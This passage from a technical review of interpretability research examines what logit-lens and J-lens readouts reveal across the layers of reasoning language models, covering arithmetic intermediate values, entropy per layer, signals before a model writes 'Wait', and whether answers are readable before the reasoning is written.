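Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, found larger differences between model families than between versions of the same model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the distribution from which a model chooses its next action, which here is a token. Tan and colleagues treat the distribution decoded at each layer as a policy of its own:

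p_l = softmax(W_U h_l)

Averaged over all the tokens in the models' answers to competition mathematics problems, the entropy of the predicted distribution starts high and falls to near zero from the first layer to the last in every model. It falls gradually in Qwen3, but in Llama it stays high until the last three layers, then drops sharply.

Tan and colleagues also decoded the input and output of each feedforward step separately to measure how the step changes the entropy. In Qwen3-4B, the output had higher entropy than the input in layers 1 to 6, about the same in layers 7 to 26, and lower in layers 27 to 36. They call these stages exploration, integration and convergence. Those names imply that a model with a spread-out distribution is considering many possible solutions, which entropy alone can't show.

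Their formula leaves out the final normalisation because including it made the curves less stable, so the entropy depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. In the invented "2x =" model, the early vector (2, 0.5) gives an entropy of 0.79 bits. A vector in the same direction but a tenth as long gives 1.57 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three tokens, and one twice as long gives 0.28 bits. Csordás and colleagues found that the residual stream grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, so some of the narrowing in these curves could come from longer vectors, without any change in which tokens the layer favours.

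Reasoning training made little difference to the curves. Qwen3-4B's curve resembled that of its base version, and the curve of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces resembled that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. The Qwen3-4B result is hard to reconcile with the delay Meng and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, although the two studies compared different pairs of models.

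### Training layer 6 directly

Tan and colleagues used the entropy pattern to choose a layer to train. They modified GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several solutions to each problem. GRPO then makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely. For the first steps of training, they applied this to the distribution decoded at layer 6 instead of the model's output distribution, though the full model still wrote the solutions. They then switched to ordinary GRPO.

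The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 |
| GRPO only | 55.1 |
| Layer 6 for 30 steps, then GRPO | 58.5 |
| Layer 6 for 50 steps, then GRPO | 42.1 |
| Layer 6 for 70 steps, then GRPO | 9.9 |
| Layer 35 first, then GRPO | 58.3 |
| GRPO with slower learning above layer 6 | 58.1 |

On AIME 2024, the 30-step version scored 36.9, compared with 32.2 for GRPO alone. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.5 to 54.1 on the same test, and its average rose from 64.2 to 66.4. The gains held across three random seeds.

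Training can raise the probability of a token that layer 6 did not favour at all. The training objective uses the ratio of the layer's new probability for a token to its old one, and this ratio starts at 1 whether the old probability was 30% or one in 100,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that layer 6 already held a usable prediction before training.

The training also changes the readout, because it updates layers 1 to 6 and the unembedding. Tan and colleagues found that layer 6's vectors became more like those of the final layers as training went on, so the training produced that similarity. The benchmarks test the whole model after further GRPO, so they don't test whether layer 6 can choose tokens by itself.

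For Qwen3-4B, the benefit may not depend on decoding an early layer. Starting with layer 35, the second-to-last, worked almost as well, and so did ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate for the layers above the sixth. The choice of layer mattered more for Qwen3-8B, which averaged 66.4 with layer 6 but 60.7 with layer 35. Showing whether the untrained layer holds a usable prediction would require readouts from that layer, checked against a control.

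### "Early" and "deep" in different model families

In two Llama-based models, Tan and colleagues got their best results by training a layer just below the top. Layer 6 was a good place to start in Qwen3 but worked very badly in these models. Training it left the smaller one with an average score of 4.4, compared with 18.6 for GRPO alone.

Other measures also vary between model families. In the family stories, the relationship words became readable earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek-Math's entropy fell mainly in the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models use more of their layers than Llama models do, and that Qwen 3 32B seems to use all of them. The claim that early layers carry local symbols while deeper layers settle the algebra therefore can't be tied to the same layer numbers, or even the same fractions of depth, in every model. A fixed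 cutoff such as the last 15% of layers may cover nearly all of the narrowing in one model family and only the end of it in another.

Even within the Llama family, the answer depends on the measure. Tan and colleagues found that Llama's distribution narrows only in the last three layers, but Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B had reached its final top prediction before the last quarter of its layers for two thirds of tokens. The studies used different versions of Llama, and Hu's version got stuck in a loop. Both results could also hold for the same model, because a token can be the most probable one for many layers while most of the probability is still spread over others.

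## In what order do the steps of a calculation appear across the layers?

When a model answers a short arithmetic problem without writing out its working, the intermediate values tend to become readable in the order of the calculation, with the answer last. The clearest case is a J-lens reading of Claude Opus 4.5, which researchers checked by patching. Almost all of the evidence comes from arithmetic, and it is much stronger for the claim that deeper layers finish a calculation than for the claim that early layers carry its symbols.

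### 21, then 42, then 49

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. They used the J-lens to track three numbers at the last position of the prompt.

| Value | Step | Where it first ranks top |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 + 17 | about 71% of the way up |
| 42 | 21 × 2 | about 79% of the way up |
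| 49 | 42 + 7 | the final layers |

None of the three numbers appears in the readout in roughly the first third of the network. Their ranks then improve together until about layer 71, where 21 moves ahead of the others (layer numbers are again percentages of depth). This shared rise may only reflect that the model is about to write a number, so the evidence for an order comes from the layers after it. The researchers sampled 25 layers, about four percentage points apart, and 21 and 42 reach the top only two sampled layers apart.

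The 21 and 42 in the chart seem to be intermediate values. They are the exact results of the first two steps, and Opus 4.5 never writes either number here, so neither is the next token. They could still be early wrong guesses at 49, like GPT-2's early prediction of "million" where the text had "billion", but it would be an odd coincidence for two wrong guesses to match those results. Patching gives a way to check.

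### Changing one value at a time

To replace 21 with 30 using Gurnee and colleagues' method, we would average the model's vectors over many prompts in which the first step gives 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it gives 21, and add the difference to the residual stream at a single layer. If later layers still have to double the value and add 7, the answer should move from 49 towards 67.

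Patches to the first value flipped the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect at earlier or later layers. Patches to 42 worked at around layer 79, and patches to 49 worked only in the last few layers. So each value affected the answer at about the depth where the J-lens first ranked it top.

The results also suggest that the patch did not insert a new final answer directly. It could have done so, because prompts whose first step gives 30 may also tend to have different final answers. But then it should also have worked in the last layers, where patching the answer does work, and it did not.

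The team also mapped the same sum in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an attribution graph, a diagram of which decoded words influence which others inside the network. The values again appeared in the order 21, 42, 49. The "42" received input from "21" and from the word "doubled", which suggests the model had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. The researchers then swapped one decoded word for another and checked the answer.

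| Swap | Calculation it implies | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Each swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction, up from a negligible probability. The first two rows are the most informative, because inserting 63 led to different answers depending on which value it replaced. If the J-lens had only been reading guesses at the output, both swaps should have pushed the model towards writing 63.

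The graph leaves out much of the calculation. It shows 21 already worked out, with some input from "seventeen" and none from "4". Swapping either "seventeen" or "4" had almost no effect on the answer. Swapping the final 7 made the answer implied by the swap more likely, but did not make it the top prediction. Most of the influence on the output flowed through parts of the vectors that the graph doesn't label. The readout therefore shows the order in which some results appear, but not how the model added 4 and 17.

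Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble with small numbers in a separate test. They swapped one number word for another at normal strength in 48 attempts, and the model never gave the answer that the new number implied. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the part of the vector that the J-lens reads, or that its internal code for them doesn't match the directions for the number tokens.

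### Intermediate values in smaller models

Intermediate values are also readable in a much smaller model, though not in every calculation. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B expressions with three one-digit numbers, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =". They used the logit lens to look for the result of the first step, here 9, in the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly. This result was the top token at some layer in 63.6% of them. It appeared between layers 16 and 27, most often at layers 18 and 19.

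Some of these hits may be coincidences. In "5 + 3 * 1 =", the first step gives 3, which is already in the prompt, so a lens output that only reflected the input would still count as a hit. The count also doesn't show how often the intermediate value appeared before the answer.

A linear probe could estimate the intermediate value well from just after the first layer, long before the lens showed it. But the model may not have multiplied the two digits by then, because a linear probe could score well on a vector that contains only the digits themselves. For all pairs of digits a and b from 1 to 9, the linear formula 5a + 5b − 25 explains 88% of the variation in their product.

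Readouts from a two-step sum can also be harder to interpret. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B a prompt with 16 sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3". To continue the pattern, the model had to answer 7 to "3+3=". The researchers compared the logit-lens scores for 6 and 7 with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums. The scores began to differ noticeably only after layer 25, and the preference for 6 over 7 fell sharply after layer 38. The researchers concluded that the model first does the normal addition and then adds 1. This is plausible, but 6 also usually follows "3+3=" in ordinary text, so it could be an early guess at the next token that later layers correct. The 42 in the Opus 4.5 example is harder to explain this way, because it is not a normal answer to the sum that model received.

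### Addition in Llama-3-8B

Even a single addition involves several steps, such as carrying. Yao Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) looked for these steps in the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (A different Yan co-wrote *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*.) The prompts had the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", and every measurement used the vector at the last position. Yan describes four stages: the layout of the sum, digit sums and carries, the digits of the result, and the output token. The evidence for the first three comes from trained linear probes, and the evidence for the fourth comes from the logit lens.

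| What was readable | Method | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the larger number comes first, second, or the two are equal | Probe | Peaks at about 10 to 14 |
| Whether a column produces a carry | Probe | Rises from about 14, near its ceiling by 19 |
| The exact sum, out of ten neighbouring values | Probe | Rises sharply from 16 to 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | Probe | High and stable after about 28 |
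| The correct next token, ranked top for the first time | Logit lens | 23 to 32, most often 29 |

The probes show that the vector already contains a good deal of information about the sum by layer 19, in a form that the output stage doesn't decode as the answer. The logit lens alone would therefore suggest that very little happens before layer 23. Yan calls this evidence correlational because the experiments never changed any of these quantities to see whether the output changed too.

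The stages are less distinct than their names suggest. The experiments test carries and whole sums, but not the sum of each column. The whole-sum probes can identify the sum by layer 19, well before the digit probes can reliably read the digits of the result. Part of that delay could come from the training data, since the whole-sum probes had 400 examples for each possible answer and the digit probes had about 100 on average.

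The carry probe has the same weakness as the probe for products. The ones column produces a carry when its two digits add to 10 or more. If the vector contained both digits, each as an amount along some direction, a linear probe could add them and compare the total with 10 by itself. The rise between layers 14 and 19 might then mark the point where attention brings the numbers to the last position, before the model has added anything.

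The ones digit of the answer is harder to explain in this way. 4 + 4 and 9 + 9 both end in 8, but the totals in between do not, so no single cutoff or range picks out the 8s. Success with the ones-digit probe is therefore better evidence that the model has done the addition, and this probe succeeds at a later layer than the others.

Yan's data can't show whether the answer is already settled at layer 19 and only translated into a token by layer 29, but *Sketchpad* (2026) reports a suitable test on a small vision-language model. With the logit lens, the correct output became the top token and stayed there from a median depth of 19 for addition and 20 for multiplication. The researchers then shifted the vector from the average for one output to the average for another. As long as the averages differ, this would change the answer even if it were stored in a form that the lens can't read. For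 multiplication, the shift changed none of the outputs at depth 19 and all of them at depth 20. For addition, it changed 31 of 80 outputs at depth 18 and 38 at depth 19. At least in this model, the answer does not seem to be present in the vector for many layers before the lens can read it.

### Attention and feedforward steps

The logit lens can also decode the vector halfway through a layer, after the attention step but before the feedforward step. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) did this with two older models as they solved problems such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". GPT-NeoX-20B got 79% of the larger additions and 97% of the smaller ones right. GPT-2 XL got none of the larger ones and 8% of the smaller ones right.

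In GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers, the readouts for the larger additions changed as follows:

1. From around layer 9, numbers in general gain probability after the feedforward steps, but they are mostly unrelated to the answer.
2. After some attention steps, one of the two numbers in the question is the top token. This happens at around layer 21 on average.
3. After the attention step in layer 37, the top token is usually "+".
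4. The correct answer climbs the ranking from around layers 35 to 40 and becomes a confident prediction only in the last layer.

For the smaller additions, the answer appeared as early as layer 26 and ranked first by layers 32 to 34. This fits the evidence in the previous section that some models need more layers for harder problems.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that attention brings in the numbers and the operator, while the feedforward steps combine them. The numbers from the question never ranked top after a feedforward step. An intervention partly supports the role of attention. Replacing the output of one attention step with its output from a different problem had marked effects at layers 12 to 19. Replacing the operator's information at layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%, although the lens doesn't reliably show "+" until layer 37.

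The paper's explanation of why GPT-2 XL can't add is less convincing. In that model, the readouts after attention and after the feedforward step looked much alike, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect that it fails because the two steps don't divide the work. But they compare only two models, which also differ in size and design. GPT-2 XL's feedforward step works on the vector that attention has just updated, whereas GPT-NeoX-20B runs the two steps in parallel on the same input and adds both results. The half-layer vector in GPT-NeoX-20B is therefore a partial sum that its feedforward step never receives. This difference in design could explain the contrast between the readouts, whether or not a model can add.

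The researchers also tried problems with three numbers, such as "75 + 16 - 48", on which GPT-NeoX-20B scored at most 12%. In 62% of these problems, the lens showed no more than one of the numbers as a top token, and the researchers suggest that too little of the question had reached the last position. However, the lens also often showed only one number in the two-number problems, which the model usually solved. The researchers say the model must hold the other number in a less explicit form in those cases. The same could be true in the problems it fails, so a missing number in the readout doesn't explain the failure.

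Results from other models give some independent support for the division of labour. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues decoded the layer where the intermediate value first appeared in Llama-3.2-3B, and in every case the value became the top prediction only after the feedforward step. Llama-3.2-3B runs its attention and feedforward steps one after the other, so the objection about GPT-NeoX-20B's design doesn't apply.

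*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite for carries in Qwen3-4B. Its probes improved most sharply on the outputs of attention steps, and the feedforward outputs mostly lagged behind. The results are compatible if attention brings in the digits from other columns and the probe itself computes whether they produce a carry. The probes were small neural networks, which can combine digits even more flexibly than a linear probe.

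### When a number takes more than one token

How a model splits numbers into tokens limits what a lens can show. The J-lens could rank 21, 42 and 49 in Opus 4.5 because each is a single token in the model's vocabulary. Likewise, Baeumel and colleagues used only numbers up to 520 because both of their models have a token for every whole number in that range.

Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time. If such a model worked through the same three steps as Opus 4.5, a lens at the position before the answer could show at most "2" for 21, "4" for 42 and "4" for 49. Readers couldn't see the last step because 42 and 49 start with the same digit. The "2" might also come from the 2 in the question rather than from 21.

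The same choice affects what "the correct token" means in Yan's results. A diagram in the paper shows 141 as one Llama-3 token, and an appendix describes the target as the "correct sum token", but the main text calls it the first digit of the sum. Choosing the whole sum from hundreds of possibilities is much harder than choosing its first digit. The diagram and the appendix are probably right, since Llama-3's vocabulary includes three-digit numbers. If so, the lens most often first picks out the complete answer at layer 29.

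Writing one digit at a time also changes the calculation. The model writes the leading digit first, but that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the ones column to 11. To write the first digit, the model needs to know how much will spill over from the right:

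14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues call the value before rounding the carry potential. They tested Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. Its mistakes clustered where the carry potential was close enough to a whole number that a small error in estimating it would change the carry. At the fifth digit of the answer, 93% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one.

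Their probes don't reproduce Yan's order, in which carries come before digits. In Qwen3-4B, the column's sum, the carry potential and the correct digit were all barely readable until layer 24 of 36, then became readable together. The models, probes and tasks differ, so this doesn't show that Yan's order is wrong, but that order may not hold for addition in general.

### From sums to equations

Sums have fixed numbers, whereas algebra also involves rearranging expressions with unknowns in them. The closest test comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, who gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations. In a simple problem of this type, "ab" and "da" are the names of two unknowns:

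ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21. What is 3da − 79?

The model has to compute 2 × 51 = 102, then 102 − 21 = 81, then 3 × 81 = 243, and finally 243 − 79 = 164.

When DeepSeek V3 had to answer immediately, the logit lens showed the chain at the position of the answer, with the starting values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. This chart combines 500 problems, so it shows a typical order rather than the course of any one calculation. The model answered only about 31% of these problems correctly without working through them first, so the orderly average doesn't mean that most of the calculations succeeded.

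Solving these equations is still mostly arithmetic, because each already has its unknown alone on the left and the model can substitute numbers without rearranging anything. To solve 2x + 3 = 7, however, the model has to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. A readout of "4" in the middle layers could be the value of 2x, but the same number would appear if the model had only calculated 7 − 3.

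*In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained language models on algebra problems whose tokens had no fixed meaning, so a model had to work out from the context how each symbol behaved. The paper found that these models learned to manipulate the symbols without relying on what the symbols stood for, unlike models trained with fixed meanings. This is evidence that transformers can learn symbolic methods, but the models were trained specially for the task. The result doesn't establish that early layers of a general reasoning model hold the symbols while later layers solve the equation.

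The lenses are also poorly suited to finding symbolic steps. An intermediate step in solving an equation is often another equation, such as 2x = 7 − 3, and a standard lens could show "x", "7" or "minus" but not how they fit together. A layerwise study of algebra could get around this by, for example, patching between pairs of equations that contain the same symbols but need different operations, such as 2x + 3 = 7 and 3x + 2 = 7, and finding the layer at which the next step changes.

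### Do symbols come early and algebra late?

Early layers carry local symbols at each symbol's own position, but this is almost trivial because the vector there starts out encoding little else. There is only weak evidence that they also do so at the position where the model has to produce the answer, which is the more interesting case. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the numbers from the question ranked top about halfway up the network on average, and "+" did so reliably only at layer 37, around the depth where the correct answer was already rising. In Llama-3-8B, the earliest information that Yan found was which of two numbers is larger, which requires comparing the numbers as well as recording them. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed none of the three tracked values in the first third of the layers, but its readouts there are mostly noise, so this is weak evidence that the values are absent.

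The second half of the claim has better support, as long as "algebra" means a short calculation with numbers. In Opus 4.5, both the lens and the patches indicate that the steps occur in order in the upper third of the network. In the other models, the correct answer also tended to become readable late. The gpt-oss-120b chart fits this pattern because "13" settled late, but the chart showed no intermediate values. Late calculation at the last position is also compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that numbers stop mattering at their own positions by about the middle of the network.

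These orders also apply only to steps that a model completes while producing one token. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its working for the same kind of equations, each value became readable just before the position where the model wrote it. A reasoning model that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can read the 21 from its own text, so it doesn't have to do both that step and the doubling in a single pass through the layers.

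## What do the layers show before a model writes "Wait" or changes course?

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution to check a step or start again, and many of them write "Wait" when they do. Just before two such models write "Wait", their middle layers give high ranks to contrast words such as "but" and conclusion words such as "so". "Wait" itself becomes prominent only about three quarters of the way through the layers.

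"Wait" is a habit of wording as well as a sign of checking. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes it about 3.4 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, and traces the word mainly to training data. The paper also examines 18 models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and whose base models hardly used the word. Their accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet 17 of the 18 still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens. A model can therefore get much better at mathematics while rarely writing "wait", and frequent use of the word in a trace may partly reflect the model's training data.

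### One position, layer by layer

Du, Gao and colleagues (*From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, 2026) applied the logit lens to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 36. Both models worked on 200 GSM8K problems, choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers averaged the lens's probabilities at each layer over all positions where the next token was "Wait" (535 for DeepSeek and 1,553 for Qwen).

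In the DeepSeek model, the average readout at this position changes as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

1. Around layer 18, "but" and "however" rise sharply to high ranks, along with "so" and "therefore".
2. At layer 21, "Wait" enters the top 20.
3. From about layer 22, "so" and "therefore" lose probability while "Wait" gains it.
4. By layer 27, the last one, "Wait" is probable enough for the model to write it.

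The order is the same in Qwen. The contrast and conclusion words are prominent around layer 23, and "Wait" is in the top 20 from layer 26 onward.

An average can't show that carrying on and turning back were both options at the same moment, even if it looks like a contest between them. Suppose the lens gave "but" 60% and "so" 0% at one position, then "but" 0% and "so" 60% at another. Each word would average 30%, although only one of them had any probability at each position. The average also mixes different uses of "Wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between a "wait" before the answer's probability jumps, when the model reconsiders its reasoning, and one after the jump, when the model rechecks it.

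The study has no comparison set of positions where the model went on to write something else, such as "So" or "Let". If "but" and "so" become prominent there too, the readout at layer 18 may show only that a new sentence is about to start.

### "Detailed" and "concise"

Du and colleagues divide most of the network into three ranges:

| Their name for the layers | DeepSeek | Qwen | What the lens shows |
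|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-control | 8–15 | 11–22 | How much reasoning to write |
| Semantic-pivot | 16–21 | 23–27 | Contrast and conclusion words |
| Behavior-overt | 22–27 | 28–35 | "Wait" and similar words |

The evidence for the first range comes from a different readout. The researchers gave each model every problem twice, once ending with "Your response must include a detailed reasoning process" and once with "concise" in place of "detailed". They subtracted one prompt's vector from the other's at the final token and decoded the difference. Decoding it in one direction gave words such as "detailed" and "extensive", and decoding it in the opposite direction gave words such as "concise" and "shorter". The pattern was clearest at layer 15 in DeepSeek and layer 22 in Qwen.

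"Extensive" is not a plausible next token there, so this is not a next-token prediction. It may partly be retained from the instruction, since the prompts differ only in the words "detailed" and "concise". The synonyms, and some Chinese words with related meanings, suggest that the difference encodes the instruction's meaning as well as the word itself.

### What the interventions changed

The researchers then tested whether these layers influence the later ones. First they added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the ordinary prompt. Then they left the prompt alone and added the difference vector d to the residual stream within the latent-control layers:

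h_l → h_l + α · d_l

A positive α pushes towards "detailed" and a negative one towards "concise". Both methods had the same effects in both models. A push towards "detailed" raised the contrast words relative to the conclusion words in the semantic-pivot layers, then raised the total probability of "Wait", "Hmm", "But" and similar tokens in the last layers. A push towards "concise" did the reverse. Stronger pushes had larger effects, until the model's text became incoherent.

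The results held when the researchers steered the DeepSeek model and looked at 371 positions before "Hmm", or at 731 positions before "Wait" on medical questions. Steering the latent-control layers also changed the length of the reasoning more reliably than steering other groups of layers.

So the earlier layers affect whether the model writes "Wait". Du and colleagues also describe a causal chain in which the control signal starts a competition between "but" and "so", which then regulates "Wait". Their experiments don't show that the competition affects "Wait", because they never edited the semantic-pivot layers directly. The added vector could raise "but" at layer 18 and "Wait" at layer 27 independently. One way to test this would be to replace the "but" part of the vector with "so" at layer 18, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether "Wait" becomes less likely.

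Their measure of competition, the probability of the contrast words divided by that of the conclusion words, also has problems. If contrast words such as "but" stay at 20% while the conclusion words fall from 10% to 5%, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. The contrast group also includes "Wait" itself, so a rise in the probability of "Wait" can raise the ratio that is supposed to explain it. In the last layers, the researchers count "Alternatively" as a word that avoids reflection, although it often introduces a new approach in a reasoning trace.

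### Content words at layer 20, connecting words at layer 30

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found a similar progression in Qwen3-8B by another method. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a hidden vector from a few directions in a large learned set. Each direction, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable thing. At each layer, they picked the five features whose average activity increased most when the model reasoned through a question rather than answering directly.

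At layer 20 of 36, the tokens that most activated those features were mainly content words such as "polynomial", "quadratic" and "vector", with some action words such as "compute" and "check". At layer 30, they were mainly words that set the direction of an argument, such as "but", "so", "thus", "if" and "not".

The two studies measure different things, so their results don't combine into one account, even though both models have 36 layers. The word lists from Zhang and colleagues show the tokens *at* which a feature is active, so the feature at layer 30 fires when the model is processing a "but" that is already in the text. The lens readout from Du and colleagues' Qwen model, which showed "but" and "so" at around layer 23, concerns a word that the model has yet to write.

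The features may also respond to words and not to any reasoning behind them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features selected in a similar way, by comparing reasoning traces with ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. They examined 248 of the remaining features further, and none passed their test for a genuine reasoning feature, which required the feature to stay active when reasoning was paraphrased and to stay inactive on text that merely sounded like reasoning.

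That test is strict, and Ma and colleagues did not apply it to Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also made a closer comparison, between two kinds of answer to the same question. But an answer with its working written out naturally contains more "but" and "so", so the same doubt remains about what their features detect.

### Longer vectors in the last quarter

The main claim in *The Tell-Tale Norm* is that the length of the hidden vector, its norm, shows how intensely a model is reasoning. In the Qwen3 models, both the norm and the activity of the selected features rise steeply in about the last quarter of the layers. Zhang and colleagues explain the link with geometry. They treat the average vector during reasoning as a base part b plus a reasoning part r, so that

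‖b + r‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖r‖² + 2‖b‖‖r‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the parts. In the late layers, they measured lengths of about 186 for b and 117 for r, with a cosine of only 0.057. The formula then gives a total length of about 225, or 21% more than the base alone. But r is, in effect, whatever differs on average between the two kinds of answer, including their style.

One experiment tested whether the long vectors matter by shrinking those above a threshold to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. This lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy much more than shrinking the same share of randomly chosen vectors. The result suggests that accuracy depends on the long vectors, but shrinking a longer vector to a tenth also removes more, so a fairer comparison would remove equal amounts in both conditions. A vector's length alone also doesn't show which words a layer favours, so it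 can't show a choice between "so" and "Wait".

### Signals that don't decode to "Wait"

A lens can miss part of what leads to "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that makes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B backtrack, or drop its current line of reasoning and try another. They averaged layer 10's vectors shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over reasoning text in general. The most effective direction came from vectors 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

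Adding this direction made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. A version computed from the original Llama model, which had no reasoning training, worked about as well on the reasoning model but did not make the original Llama backtrack. This version did not favour "wait" or "but" when multiplied by the unembedding. Directions from later layers did decode to such words, but were less effective at causing backtracking.

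A logit-lens chart of the position just before "Wait" can therefore miss signs of backtracking in earlier layers and at earlier tokens. The J-lens, which appeared a year later, might detect such a direction because it includes effects on later tokens. However, the direction only partly explains backtracking, since it is present in much of the text and the model sometimes backtracks without it.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied layer 15 of the same model at the token immediately before "wait". They estimated how much setting each of 32,768 features to zero would change the probability of "wait", then kept the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. This is better evidence of opposing influences at one position than the averaged readouts, because it estimates effects on the model's output.

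The features that make "wait" less likely can do more than make the model carry on. When the researchers strengthened some of them while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100, it returned to its initial approach or repeatedly wrote that it didn't know. Strengthening another made it wrap up, and reversing that feature made it look for other possibilities. These results come from a single prompt, and the edits were large enough that some produced nonsense. Still, the examples suggest that a contest between "but" and "so" is too simple a description.

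### Are "but" and "so" provisional predictions?

Du and colleagues' readouts before "Wait" are intermediate predictions in the strict sense, and most of the words in them are plausible at that point in the text. "But", "So" and "Let" are also among the most likely tokens at the last layer, so they are real candidates for the next word.

A "but" at layer 18 could be the start of "But wait", in which case the later layers changed only the wording. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined reflections that merely confirm what the model has already written. Among those starting with "But", the next word was "wait" 38% of the time.

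Some of the decoded words look less like guesses at the next token. In both models, the contrast words include Chinese words for "but" and "however", although the problems are in English. The middle layers may hold something closer to the idea of a contrast, which the lens can only express as words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens also showed "BUT" in Claude when researchers wrote the start of a reply that went against Claude's preferences. There the word looks like a reaction to the text rather than a guess at how it continues.

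The lens therefore supports calling these words provisional predictions, but not the claim that the model weighed them against each other, because when "Wait" gains probability, other words must lose it whether or not anything in the network compares them. The interventions also show that the state of earlier layers influences which words become most probable.

### Corrections without a "Wait"

A model can also correct its answer without writing out the correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started reasoning traces with a mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the models continue. In 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, then gave the right final answer. They corrected the mistake in the reasoning itself less than 6%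 of the time. When the researchers planted no mistake, such silent recoveries occurred in at most 1.9% of cases.

Phan and colleagues averaged the hidden vectors over the tokens of these recovered answers and subtracted the average for answers that followed correct reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the logit lens decoded the difference at layer 57 of 64 as "Wait", "but" and "however". Because the averages cover whole answers rather than the positions just before a "Wait", these words describe how the two groups of answers differ and aren't predictions of the next token.

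Adding the difference vector made the models better at finding mistakes in other solutions. For example, Qwen3-4B found 56% of the mistakes in one set of flawed solutions with a vector computed in the same way, up from 52% without it. The vector therefore has some effect on checking, but it may partly encode the mismatch between a correct answer and the faulty working above it.

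## Is the final answer readable before the reasoning is written?

On simple factual questions, a lens can usually read the final answer before the model has written any reasoning, but it usually can't on puzzles that combine several clues. An early readout supports the conclusion that the model had already decided, and that the written steps didn't contribute to the answer, only if the readout depends on the particular question and the model gives the same answer when the steps are missing. Otherwise, the readout could just be the most likely answer to questions of that kind, or the model could still need the steps to reach its answer.

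### Searching the question for the answer

Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vectors at a question's tokens can't contain anything from the reasoning that the model writes afterwards. Zahedi and colleagues used this to study the chat version of Gemma-3-4B. One of their prompts asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and told the model to reason in steps. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens did so from layer 27. The researchers chose a landmark outside the capital so that the lens couldn't be showing the landmark's own city.

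They then asked the model 400 questions, 100 of each of four types, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. A 40-token question has 1,360 combinations of layer and token to check, so the correct word could rank first at one of them by chance. As a control, they ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer, such as "Lisbon" where the answer was "Madrid".

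| Type of question | Answered correctly | Answer first, logit lens | Answer first, J-lens | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: one fact, such as a capital | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop: a fact about the country where a celebrity was born | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deduction, or tracking changes in a story | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
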